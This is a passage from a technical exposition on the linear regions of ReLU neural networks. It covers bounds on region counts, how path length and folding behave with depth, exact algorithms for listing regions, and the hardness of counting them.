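With two inputs the boundaries are bent lines, which have a length, and with three they are bent surfaces, which have an area. Hanin and Rolnick give an exact formula for the expected amount of boundary in a set K. Each neuron contributes the integral over K of the average of

(length of the neuron's gradient at x) × (probability density of the bias value that makes the preactivation zero at x),

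where the average includes only cases in which a path of active neurons connects the neuron to the output. This is the crossing argument again, with the gradient in place of the slope. Under He initialisation, they derive upper and lower bounds that are both proportional to the number of neurons. For 64 neurons in one layer, Özkan and Hirsch predict a total boundary length of 76.68 inside a disc of radius 1, and their simulations gave 76.22.

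The length of the boundary does not determine the number of regions. Ten parallel lines divide the plane into 11 regions, while ten lines in general position make 56. To bound the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick therefore count corners. For a network with N neurons and n inputs, where N is at least n, they prove that

(expected number of regions that meet a cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (cN)ⁿ / n!

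The constant c depends on the sizes of the gradients and on how concentrated the biases are, but the depth does not appear separately.

The proof has four steps:

1. The part of a region that lies inside the cube is a bounded polytope, so it has at least one corner.
2. Each of these corners is a point where k neuron boundaries meet a k-dimensional face of the cube. Here the cube's own corners count as faces with k = 0, and the whole cube as the face with k = n.
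3. The formula for boundary volume extends to places where several boundaries meet. It bounds the expected number of such points by a constant to the power k, times the number of ways to choose k neurons, times the volume of the faces.
4. At most 2^k regions touch each point, so adding up the points bounds the number of regions.

For large N, most of the total comes from corners inside the cube, where n boundaries meet. There are about Nⁿ/n! ways to choose n neurons, which explains the form of the bound. The theorem requires the cube to exceed a minimum size because even a tiny cube meets at least one region, so the number of regions per unit of volume would otherwise have no upper limit.

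### The prediction for 96 neurons

The theorem alone does not predict the number of regions, because it leaves c unspecified. Hanin and Rolnick estimate the number with an informal argument about wide networks. Under He initialisation, the gradients of neurons in different layers have the same covariance, and gradients within a layer are only weakly correlated. On average, a neuron in a late layer should therefore cut existing regions about as often as one in the first layer, and the whole input space should contain about as many regions as it would for a single layer with the same total number of neurons.

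A single layer of 96 neurons with two inputs makes 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions. Hanin and Rolnick use the approximation Nⁿ/n! for N neurons and n inputs, which gives 96²/2 = 4,608. They found about this many regions in newly initialised networks with three layers of 32 neurons.

The next table extends the comparison to other depths. The third column comes from the folding construction and the last from the one-layer formula.

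| Layers of 32 | Neurons | Regions that some weights reach | Average suggested for random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 529 | 529 |
| 2 | 64 | 135,424 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 96 | 34,668,544 | 4,657 |
| 5 | 160 | about 2.3 trillion | 12,881 |

"Few" regions means few for the network's depth. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as long as the network has many more neurons than inputs. When it has no more neurons than inputs, the theorem's limit is 2^N per unit of volume, which is no better than counting every conceivable activation pattern. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for a network of 96 neurons that takes all 784 pixels of an image as input. It is useful again for counting the regions along a line or plane through the input space, because the network restricted to that line or plane has only one or two inputs.

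Similar bounds hold for maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) reports that the region counts of these networks at initialisation match its upper bounds up to constant factors.

### Local density and total number

Multiplying all the biases by the same positive number enlarges or shrinks the whole pattern of regions without changing how many there are. Doubling the biases of the four-neuron network, for instance, moves the corner at (0.75, 0.25) to (1.5, 0.5), and there are still ten regions. In a network with two inputs, doubling the biases divides the number of regions per unit of area by about four, at least where the regions are small and evenly spread.

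Bounds on local density can therefore be misleading when applied to a large area. In their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick give the biases a variance of only 10⁻⁶, or a standard deviation of 0.001. For a network with one input, the arctangent formula then gives about 450 crossings per unit length at the origin for each first-layer neuron. Multiplying this density by the length of the interval from −1 to 1 would give 900 crossings per neuron, but each neuron has only one, very likely within a few thousandths of the origin. As *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) points out, concentrating the biases may raise the density of regions in some places but inevitably lowers it elsewhere.

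Scaling the weights affects each layer differently, so the pattern of regions does not simply shrink. In a network with three hidden layers, doubling every weight has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases of the first layer by 2, those of the second by 4 and those of the third by 8. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that the total number of regions stays about the same, and in their tests with two inputs it did not depend strongly on the scale of the weights. Özkan and Hirsch's leading term supports this for one input, because its integral over the whole line is one per neuron for any weight and bias variances.

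If all biases are zero, multiplying an input by a positive number does not change its activation pattern, so every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting a network's biases to zero never increases the number of regions. They also argue informally that, with zero biases, the number of regions grows no faster than n × N^(n−1), where N is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. For 96 neurons and two inputs this is 192, the number of wedges that 96 lines through a point create.

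### When the conditions fail

The cube theorem requires the weights and biases to be continuously distributed. The density of the biases, given all the weights, must also stay below a fixed limit, and the neurons' gradients must have bounded average size at every input. Zero biases violate the condition on the biases, so Hanin and Rolnick treat them separately.

Narrow, deep networks can have very large gradients. Under He initialisation, the known bound on gradient size grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. That sum is 0.1 for ten layers of 100 neurons and 2.5 for ten layers of four. The bound on the number of regions can therefore still depend on depth through the constant c, unless each layer has many more neurons than the network has layers.

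The theorem allows weights and biases to depend on one another, so it can apply during training too. But training might make the gradients larger or concentrate the biases, and the theorem does not rule this out. Hanin and Rolnick expect the gradients of very wide networks to stay bounded, but have not fully proved it.

A single trained network has fixed weights, so there is no distribution to average over. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) add a little Gaussian noise to the network's biases and keep its weights fixed. They define its local complexity as the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around inputs drawn from the data. The same formula of gradient times bias density applies. It gives an upper bound proportional to the sum of the neurons' average gradient lengths, so a network whose neurons have small gradients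 near the data must have few boundaries there.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

From an input x, the distance to the nearest boundary of its activation region is the smallest value, over all hidden neurons, of

|preactivation at x| / (length of the preactivation's gradient at x).

For each neuron, this is the distance to the hyperplane where its preactivation would reach zero if the current affine formula held everywhere. Some of these hyperplanes lie partly or wholly outside the region, where the formula no longer holds. But no neuron switches before the nearest hyperplane is reached, so the smallest distance is exactly the distance to the region's boundary.

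At the input (2, 1) of the four-neuron network, the preactivations of h₁, h₂, g₁ and g₂ are 2, 1, 2 and 0.5. Their gradients have lengths 1, 1, √2 and √2, so the distances to their boundaries are 2, 1, 1.41 and 0.35. The boundary of g₂ is therefore the nearest, and the closest point on it is (1.75, 1.25).

For an input chosen at random from a fixed bounded set, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average distance to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, N. If the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume is at most CN, for some constant C, then the points within a small distance ε of a boundary fill at most a fraction of about 2εCN of the volume. With ε = 1/(4CN), at least about half of the volume lies farther than ε from any boundary, so the average distance is at least about 1/(8CN). In networks with 784 inputs at initialisation, they found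 that the average distance multiplied by N was the same for every architecture they tried.

They also use this distance as a rough lower estimate of how far an input must move before the network classifies it differently. Two inputs in the same region share one affine formula, so a large difference in output between them is less likely, but still possible because an affine function can change sign within a region.

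### Rare networks with very many regions

The average number of regions can be small even though some constructions have exponentially many, as long as their weights are rare enough. The number of regions is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches a given value is at most the average divided by that value. If the average for three layers of 32 neurons is 4,657, at most about one random network in 7,400 can have 34,668,544 regions or more. For five layers, the limit is about one in 176 million.

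*On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* shows how exponential growth could return. It considers layers with independent, identically distributed random weights and bounds the expected density of breakpoints along a path. If each layer stretches distances by an average factor of at most D, the bound for L layers is proportional to

1 + D + D² + … + D^(L−1).

For ten layers, the sum is 10 if D = 1 and 1,023 if D = 2. The ten tents, which have slopes of 2 and −2, also create 1,023 breakpoints. Because the sum is an upper bound, a large D permits exponential growth but does not guarantee it.

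A network with random weights can still have exponentially many regions. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, build networks four neurons wide in which each layer computes a triangle like the tent, but with its peak at any chosen position a between 0 and 1. A network with d layers has 2^d regions wherever the peaks are, so the peaks can be chosen at random. With 20 layers, 80 neurons make more than a million regions. In the basic version of a layer, a sets both the bias −a and the outgoing weight 1/a, so the weights determine the bias. The cube theorem does not allow this dependence. The triangles also have slopes steeper than 1 on both sides, so distances grow in every layer.

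An average does not show how much individual networks differ. A single layer in general position always has the same number of regions, but in deeper networks the number varies with the weights. Hanin and Rolnick suspect, but do not prove, that depth affects this variation and not the average. Özkan and Hirsch also give results only for averages, and they give no formula for the number of regions with two or more inputs.

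## What happens to a straight path: bends, folds and length

A straight path through input space becomes a chain of straight pieces in every feature space. Each layer can add breakpoints to the chain and keeps those that earlier layers made. Under He initialisation, the chain's expected length falls slightly with depth, although many researchers believed for several years that it grows exponentially in random networks. The chain can also fold, returning neurons that switched along the way to their starting state.

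### Where the breakpoints come from

Suppose the input moves in a straight line at constant speed. Each first-layer preactivation changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Between crossings, the first layer's output also changes at a constant rate, so it traces a chain of straight pieces. On each piece, every second-layer preactivation changes at a constant rate and crosses zero at most once, and each crossing splits the piece where it occurs. The old breakpoints remain because the rates change there. The same thing happens at each later layer.

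A layer of d neurons can therefore split each piece into at most d + 1 parts. Three layers of 32 neurons can produce at most 33³ = 35,937 pieces, although wide networks with random weights average only about one breakpoint per neuron.

The path's image in a later layer does not have to bend at every breakpoint. A bend remains only if some neuron that is on at that breakpoint receives the signal, but Kogan and colleagues point out that this almost always happens in wide layers with random weights.

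Activation regions are convex, so a straight path never returns to a region it has left. Raghu and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem on convex polytopes. A single neuron can still switch on and off many times along the path, as long as each switch produces a new activation pattern.

### An exact procedure

The method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, which gave the breakpoints of the path in the four-neuron network, works for any depth:

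1. Start with a list that contains the two endpoints of the path.
2. Apply the next layer's weights and biases to every point in the list. This adds no breakpoints, because an affine map sends straight pieces to straight pieces.
3. For each pair of neighbouring points and each neuron, compare the preactivations p and q at the two points. If their signs differ, insert a new point at the fraction −p/(q − p) of the way.
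4. Apply ReLU to every point, and return to step 2 for the next layer.

Each point also has a time t on the original path. Within a piece, t increases linearly, so the fraction from step 3 also locates the breakpoint in input space.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate a single layer with an invented loan-approval network. Its inputs are age in years and income in thousands of dollars, and its two preactivations are −1.7 × age + income + 3 and 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3. For a person whose income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30, the first preactivation rises from −1 to 2 and reaches zero a third of the way along, at age 23.3. The second falls from 4 to −2 and reaches zero two thirds of the way along, at age 26.7. Three affine formulas therefore describe the network's output over the decade, with changes at those two ages.

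For networks with more than 60,000 neurons, the calculation often takes only seconds, because most neurons never switch on or off along the path. Listing all the regions of such a network would be infeasible.

Testing a finite number of points is less reliable. In a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that their sampled points had missed a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range of "weak left". They also checked a popular method of explaining image classifiers, which averages the output's slope along a straight path from a black image to the image being classified. The slope is constant on each piece of the path, so the exact average is a finite sum. On three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the usual approximation from samples had mean errors of 24 to 45 per cent. The paths averaged about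 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces in the three networks, excluding images for which the approximation converged very slowly.

### Direction, speed and collapse

On one piece of the path, every neuron keeps its state, and the network up to layer ℓ is an affine map with the matrix

M = D_ℓ W_ℓ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

The image then moves at velocity Mv, so it runs in the direction of Mv, and its length is the magnitude of Mv multiplied by the time the piece lasts.

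In the four-neuron network, a straight path runs from (−1.6, 2) to (2, −1.6) as time goes from 0 to 1. Its velocity is (3.6, −3.6), and it crosses five boundaries. The table shows the path's image after the second layer.

| x runs from | Pattern | Velocity after layer 2 | Length after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 to −0.6 | 01 10 | (−3.6, 0) | 1 |
| −0.6 to 0 | 01 00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 11 00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
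| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 10 01 | (0, 3.6) | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 11 | (3.6, 3.6) | 1.41 |

In the first row, only h₂ and g₁ are on. The rows of M are (0, 1) and (0, 0), which gives the image a velocity of (−3.6, 0). In the next three rows, the whole second layer is off, so M is zero and the image stays at the origin. h₁ and h₂ switch during this stretch without producing a bend. Over the whole path, an input of length 5.09 becomes a chain of length 2.91.

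A piece shrinks to a point exactly when Mv = 0, which can happen even when M is not zero. On the earlier path from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), for example, the image stays at one point while h₁, h₂ and g₁ are on and g₂ is off, because g₁ then depends only on x + y, which is constant along the path. Unless the direction or the weights are special in this way, a piece shrinks to a point only where an entire layer is off.

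M also determines how sharply the chain bends. When a neuron switches on, the velocity of the next layer's preactivations changes by the neuron's outgoing weights multiplied by the rate at which its own preactivation is rising. The change is therefore large only if the preactivation is rising fast or the weights are large.

### The claim of exponential growth

Raghu and colleagues proposed the length of a path's image as a measure of how complex a network's function is. They considered random networks with d hidden layers of width k, whose weights have variance σ²/k. He initialisation corresponds to σ² = 2. For ReLU networks, their theorem says that the expected length after d layers is at least of the order of

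(σ√k / √(k + 1))^d × (length of the input path).

With σ² = 2, the base is close to 1.41, so the length would grow by at least 41 per cent per layer in wide networks.

The theorem's proof compares a point on the path with a nearby point and tracks only the part of their difference that is perpendicular to the first point's position vector. The path must therefore always have some motion in that perpendicular direction. Raghu and colleagues describe this condition as "not a line", but taken literally it excludes only lines through the origin.

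They also counted neuron transitions, the moments at which a neuron moves from one linear piece of its activation function to another. For ReLU a transition is a switch between on and off. Their test paths were circular arcs between two images x₀ and x₁ from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

x(t) = cos(πt/2) x₀ + sin(πt/2) x₁.

Raghu and colleagues report that the number of transitions grew exponentially with depth but not with width, and that it depended strongly on the scale of the initial weights. But they report this growth for bounded activation functions, especially tanh and hard tanh. Hard tanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces any number outside that range with the nearer limit.

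Their explanation for the growth also depends on the bounded outputs. If the weights are very large, almost every hard tanh neuron sits at −1 or 1. When one of its k inputs flips, a neuron in the next layer also flips if the weight on that input outweighs the sum of all the others. This has a probability on the order of 1/√k, so each neuron responds to roughly √k of the neurons below it, and the number of transitions grows by a factor of about √k per layer. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the argument does not apply to ReLU neurons.

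### The missing factor of 2

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the theorem for ReLU networks had lost a factor of 2. Apart from a negligible term, the last step of the proof gives a growth factor per layer of

σ√k / (2√(k + 1)).

Raghu and colleagues dropped the 2 as an unimportant constant, but it is raised to the power d, so omitting it multiplies the bound by 1,024 for ten layers. With width 50, He initialisation and the remaining constant set to 1, the printed formula gives growth by a factor of about 29. The corrected formula gives a factor of about 0.028, which allows the path to shrink. Raghu and colleagues confirmed the error in correspondence.

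Price and Tanner had already repeated the faulty bound in *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks* (2019). Their own theorem has a simpler proof that also covers networks with many zero weights. For fully connected Gaussian networks, the theorem gives a factor of σ/√(2π) per layer, which exceeds 1 only if σ² is above 6.28, about three times the He value.

A lower bound cannot show that a path stays short, so Hanin and colleagues calculated the expected length itself. For He initialisation with Gaussian weights and biases, the expected ratio of output length to input length is approximately

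√(n_out/n_in) × C × exp(−(5/8) Σ 1/width).

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the sum runs over the hidden layers. The formula leaves out a correction in the exponent of order Σ 1/width². The constant C depends only on the number of outputs. It is 0.80 for one output and 0.95 for five, and approaches 1 as the number grows.

Consider ten hidden layers of width 50, with five inputs and five outputs. The square root is 1, C is 0.9515 and the sum is 10/50 = 0.2. The expected ratio is therefore

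0.9515 × exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.84.

With 784 inputs and ten outputs, the same hidden layers would give about 0.10, mainly because the output space has so few dimensions.

The 5/8 comes from following a very short step along the path through one hidden layer. The layer multiplies the step's length by a random factor. He initialisation keeps the average of the factor's square at 1 when successive layers have equal width, but the factor varies, so its own average is slightly below 1. The variance of the square is 5/width, of which 4/width comes from the random weights and 1/width from the random number of neurons that are on. Taking the square root makes the average shortfall one eighth of this variance, or 5/(8 × width).

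The factors from different layers are independent, so their averages multiply. The worst case would require every layer to stretch most strongly in the direction in which the previous layer's output moves, and independent random matrices do not line up like this. The result is the same at every point and in every direction, so it holds for curved paths as well as straight ones.

Hanin and colleagues also show that very large output lengths are rare. They prove that, for a path of length 1, the average squared output length is at most n_out/n_in. If the network has as many outputs as inputs, at most one network in a hundred can therefore stretch a given path tenfold, whatever its depth. A similar bound applies to two-dimensional patches of input space. In the example with ten layers, it limits their expected area to about 0.82 of the original.

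### What the simulations found

Hanin and colleagues tested the formula on a fixed line segment of length 1, using networks with five inputs and five outputs and averaging over 500 random initialisations for each architecture. The mean lengths closely followed the prediction and decreased with depth, faster in narrow networks than in wide ones. The earlier lower bounds were far below the measured values. In a second experiment, with 100 combinations of input and output sizes up to 50, length grew as the square root of their ratio.

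They also compared networks whose hidden layers all had width 20 with networks that mixed widths of 30 and 10. Ten layers of width 20 have Σ 1/width = 0.5, while five of width 30 and five of width 10 have 0.67, although both networks contain 200 neurons. The formula predicts ratios of about 0.70 and 0.63. In the simulations, the mean fell as this sum grew, and the standard deviation did not generally increase with depth.

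### Larger weights bring the growth back

If every weight is c times as large as under He initialisation, each weight matrix multiplies the expected length by an extra factor of c. The ten-layer example has eleven weight matrices, counting the one before the output. Doubling the weight variance sets c to √2 and raises the expected ratio from 0.84 to about 38. Hanin and colleagues therefore attribute the exponential growth in earlier studies to unrealistically large weights.

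As in the four-neuron network, a longer path doesn't necessarily have more breakpoints. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all weights by the same number above 1 lengthens the path's image but doesn't move the breakpoints. With hard tanh, each coordinate stays between −1 and 1, so a very long path has to turn back repeatedly inside a small box. This helps explain why Raghu and colleagues found that the number of transitions was proportional to length in hard tanh networks.

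Hanin and colleagues' theorem applies only before training. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, starting from σ² = 2. They followed a circular path between two of the images. Before training, the path's length did not grow exponentially from layer to layer. After training it did, except in layers that shrink or summarise the image. The weights had grown in every layer, as one would expect from the factor of c. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, shortened the paths in a similar network.

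Training can shorten paths as well as lengthen them. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of the same research, reports that circular paths between MNIST images became shorter during training when σ² started at 16 and longer when it started at 3. Paths between random points changed in the same directions, but more slowly. Raghu and colleagues interpret this as a compromise, because the network must vary enough to fit the data but remain stable under small changes to its input.

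### Folding along a path

As a point moves along a straight line in input space, its distance from the start always increases. The Hamming distance between the activation patterns at the start and at the current point is the number of hidden neurons whose states differ. This number can fall as the point moves on, and when it does, the path has folded.

One hidden layer cannot produce such a fold. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane, and a straight path crosses a hyperplane at most once, so a neuron that has switched never switches back. A later neuron's boundary may bend, which can let the path cross it twice.

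This happens on the path from (−1.6, 2) to (2, −1.6) in the four-neuron network. The patterns in the table above differ from the first one in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3 neurons. The last number is lower because g₁ starts on, switches off at x = −0.6 and switches on again at x = 1. After the second layer, the g₁ coordinate goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The parallel path from (−1, 3) to (3, −1) stays on one side of g₁'s boundary. It has no fold, and its patterns differ from its first one in 0, 1, 2 and 3 neurons.

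Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, define a measure of folding,

χ = 1 − (largest distance from the starting pattern) / (total number of switches).

The folded path reaches a distance of 4 and has five switches, so χ = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The parallel path has χ = 1 − 3/3 = 0. If each recorded step contains only one switch, χ is zero exactly when the distance never falls. *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) states this for all sequences of patterns, but it can fail if several neurons switch in one recorded step. In the sequence 000, 100, 010, the distance never falls (it is 0, 1 and 1), yet χ is 2/3.

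The value of χ can depend on the direction of travel. Lewandowski and colleagues give the sequence 000, 111, 001, which has five switches in either direction. Starting from 000, the largest distance from the starting pattern is 3, so χ is 0.4. Starting from 001, the largest distance is 2, so χ is 0.6.

χ is close to 1 only when neurons switch many times. On a path across the chain of ten tents, ten neurons switch a total of 1,023 times, but the distance never exceeds 10, so χ is about 0.99.

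χ detects a fold only where it makes some neuron switch back. Suppose a first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron adds them and subtracts 1, which gives it the preactivation |x| − 1. From x = −2 to x = 2, there are four switches and the largest distance is 3, so χ is 0.25. If the neuron adds 1 instead of subtracting it, its preactivation is |x| + 1 and it never switches off. The layer still folds the line at zero and sends x and −x to the same value, but χ is now zero.

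### Measured folding

Lewandowski and colleagues first applied the measure to CantorNet, a network with hand-chosen weights that repeats the same few layers. Each repetition makes the boundary between its two classes more ragged. With one repetition, they found a short path on which χ is 0 counting only the first layer's neurons but 1/2 counting the neurons in all layers. With two repetitions, a horizontal path across the whole input square had a χ of about 0.7.

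They then trained networks with 60 hidden neurons on MNIST, in six arrangements from two layers of 30 to ten layers of six. They measured χ on about a million straight paths for each of the 100 pairs of digits. For each arrangement, they took the median χ over the paths with some folding. This median rose with depth (correlation 0.987).

The correlation rests on six networks trained from one random seed. Lewandowski and colleagues tried five seeds, but only two gave the accuracy they wanted, and even with the best seed the ten-layer network reached only about 85 per cent. Networks that trained poorly folded much less. From this, they suggest that folding helps a network generalise to new data, but folding could equally be a side effect of successful training. A more direct test would be to use a training method that rewards folding, which *The Space Between* proposes but does not try.

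In larger networks, the typical value of χ hardly changed, but folding became far more common. The share of paths with any folding rose from 35 per cent with two layers of 30 neurons to 97 per cent with two layers of 300. With three layers, it rose from 44 per cent at 20 neurons per layer to 99 per cent at 200. A single neuron that switches twice is enough to make χ positive, so having ten times as many neurons should produce some increase.

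These measurements used equally spaced points along each path, which can miss narrow regions. A path through a deep network can meet more regions than the network has neurons. The folded path above meets six regions in a network with four neurons, and the ten tents have 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons. These are counterexamples to the claim by Lewandowski and colleagues that a path through a network with N neurons meets at most N regions, from which they argue that N points should be enough.

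*The Space Between* introduces a better sampling method that halves the step whenever two successive patterns differ in more than one neuron, down to a minimum step size. The sampler misses nothing between two identical patterns, because each pattern's region is convex, but it can miss switches between patterns that differ in one neuron. In the earlier example with patterns 011, 010, 110 and 111, the first and last differ in only one neuron. A sampler that steps directly from one to the other records one switch and gives χ = 0, whereas the full sequence has three switches and χ = 1/3. The layer-by-layer procedure of Sotoudeh and Thakur finds all three switches.

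## Listing every region of a small network

Finding the breakpoints on a straight path takes seconds even in a large network, but finding every region of the input space is feasible only when the network is small and has few inputs. A complete list gives the exact number of regions in a particular trained network and shows which regions share walls. The theorems so far give only a maximum region count over all weights or an average over random weights.

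### Adding one neuron at a time

One exact method starts with a bounded box of inputs as its only region and adds the neurons in layer order. For each existing region, it computes the new neuron's preactivation at every corner. The preactivation is affine on the region, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners. The neuron's boundary cuts the region in two if the preactivation is positive at some corners and negative at others, and misses the region if the sign is the same at every corner. This works at any depth because boundaries bend only at the walls of existing regions.

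In the four-neuron network, the first layer cuts the square where x and y run from −2 to 2 into four quadrants. On the upper right quadrant, the preactivation of g₁ is −1 at (0, 0), 1 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 3 at (2, 2), so g₁ cuts that quadrant. On the lower left quadrant, it is −1 at all four corners, so g₁ does not cut it.

Working region by region repeats a lot of calculation. The new corner at (1, 0), for example, lies on the edge between two quadrants, so the program finds it twice. With d inputs, an edge typically borders 2^(d−1) regions. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids the repetition by storing only corners and edges. For each new neuron, the program does the following:

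1. It evaluates the neuron's preactivation at every corner.
2. It finds the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
3. It places a new corner on each of these edges, at the point where the preactivation reaches zero, and splits the edge there.
4. It joins the new corners in pairs. Each two-dimensional face that the boundary cuts has exactly two split edges, and a new edge connects their new corners.

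The edge from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is an example of step 3. The preactivation of g₂ is −1.5 at (0, 1) and 0.5 at (1, 0), so the new corner is three quarters of the way along the edge, at (0.75, 0.25). The table shows the whole calculation in the square.

| After adding | Corners | Edges | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| h₁ | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| h₂ | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| g₁ | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| g₂ | 17 | 26 | 10 |

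The program does not need to store the regions, because it can rebuild them from the sign sequences of the edges. But 12 of the 17 corners lie on the border of the square and have nothing to do with the network. This overhead grows with the number of inputs, since a d-dimensional cube has 2^d corners before the first cut.

On a graphics processor, edge subdivision handles millions of cells in seconds, but Berzins finds it impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. In one application, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons represented the outline of a rabbit. The edges showed which neurons were off along the whole outline, and removing those neurons reduced the network from 2,751 parameters to 589.

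*SplineCam* (2023) subdivides regions on a bounded slice of the input space, usually a flat two-dimensional one. It is slower than edge subdivision (about 20 times slower in Berzins's tests), but because it only covers a slice, it can work on networks with very many inputs. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), it can draw the regions of industrial-scale networks. It also finds points exactly on the boundary between two classes.

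### Crossing one wall at a time

The other main method needs no box. It starts from a single region and explores outwards. Gaines and Bi use this version:

1. Run any input through the network and record which neurons are on.
2. Write down the linear inequality that each neuron contributes to the region.
3. Find the inequalities that form walls with a linear program, as Woods and colleagues do. Here the program loosens each inequality by 1 in turn and checks whether a point can then break the original one while satisfying all the others.
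4. Flip the state of the neuron behind each wall. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side.
5. Record that the two regions are neighbours, add the new one to a queue if it has not appeared before, and continue until the queue is empty.

In the four-neuron network, suppose the search has reached the region with pattern 10 00, where x > 0, y ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 0.5. Loosening x ≤ 1 to x ≤ 2 changes nothing because the last inequality still limits x to 0.5, so the boundary of g₁ forms no wall here. Loosening x ≤ 0.5 to x ≤ 1.5 lets x reach 1, so the boundary of g₂ forms a wall, and the region beyond it has pattern 10 01. The complete search solves 40 linear programs, four for each region, and finds 10 regions and 14 pairs of neighbours.

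The search reaches every region because some straight line between any two regions crosses walls one at a time. If the search stops early, the regions it has found are still exact, but they all lie near the starting point.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines wall-crossing with the layer-by-layer structure. The program finds the regions that the first layer makes, then searches inside each one by crossing only the walls that the second layer adds, and repeats this for each later layer. Each region lies inside a single region of the previous layer, so many processors can work separately without sharing a list of visited regions. A geometric routine finds all the walls and corners of a region at once, replacing a linear program for each neuron. The program also handles networks in which unusually many boundaries meet at one point. Yarbrough and colleagues needed this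 because their proofs that control systems are stable use networks with many boundaries through the origin.

They timed the program on a 64-core processor against Gaines and Bi's. All the counts cover only a bounded set of inputs.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Hyperlyve | Gaines and Bi's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 5 s | 72 s |
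| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8 s | 1,212 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 78 s | over an hour |
| LunarLander (simulated landing) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 5 s | 37 s |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s | over an hour |

The number of neurons does not reliably predict how hard it is to list a network's regions. The two networks with eight inputs differ by a factor of four in neurons and almost 9,000 in regions. The number of inputs can matter more. Berzins cites a count by Serra and colleagues for a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The network has only 22 hidden neurons but millions of regions, and counting them took tens of hours.

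### Counting is hard even in principle

A program can count the regions of a single layer in general position without visiting each one, because the one-layer formula gives the number. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast method that works for all networks is therefore unlikely to exist, since it could also be used to quickly count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

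The difficult cases have hyperplanes in special positions. Suppose each neuron compares two inputs by computing ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ). Three inputs and all three comparisons give six regions instead of eight, because x₁ > x₂, x₂ > x₃ and x₃ > x₁ cannot all hold, and neither can all three reversed. We can draw the inputs as points in a graph, with an edge for each comparison. Counting regions is then the same as counting the ways to give every edge a direction without creating a loop, which was already known to be #P-hard.

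Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region is hard. Stargalla and colleagues translate a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs, where 1 means true and 0 means false. First-layer neurons lower the output wherever a condition of the puzzle fails or an input is far from both 0 and 1. A single second-layer neuron outputs a positive number at each solution and zero away from the solutions. If the puzzle has no solution, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one linear region. If there is a solution, the network has more than one, so a fast test for a second region could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly. Checking whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is therefore also hard.

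A third hidden layer makes it possible to control how many regions each solution adds. The network for a puzzle with n variables and k solutions then has exactly 1 + k × 2ⁿ linear regions. With 20 variables, it has one region if there is no solution and at least 1,048,577 if there is one, so even a very rough estimate would be enough to determine whether a solution exists.

The results for two and three layers concern linear regions. Deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is trivial, because any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight divides input space in two. All these theorems are about the worst case, and the regions of typical trained networks may be easier to count. But listing the regions always takes at least as many steps as there are regions.

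### At most 2d neighbours on average

Two regions are neighbours if they share a wall. Gaines and Bi (ICLR 2026) prove that for a network with d inputs and almost any weights, the average region has at most 2d neighbours, whatever the width and depth. A cube in a regular d-dimensional grid also has 2d neighbours. With two inputs, the average region therefore has at most four sides. The four-neuron network has 10 regions and 14 walls, and each wall belongs to two regions, so its regions have 2.8 neighbours on average.

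The proof works by removing one neuron from the last layer and counting the regions and walls that disappear. Suppose the neuron's boundary consists of p flat pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the neuron adds p regions. Each piece is also a new wall, and the boundary splits an older wall in two wherever it crosses one. Let q be the number of these crossings.

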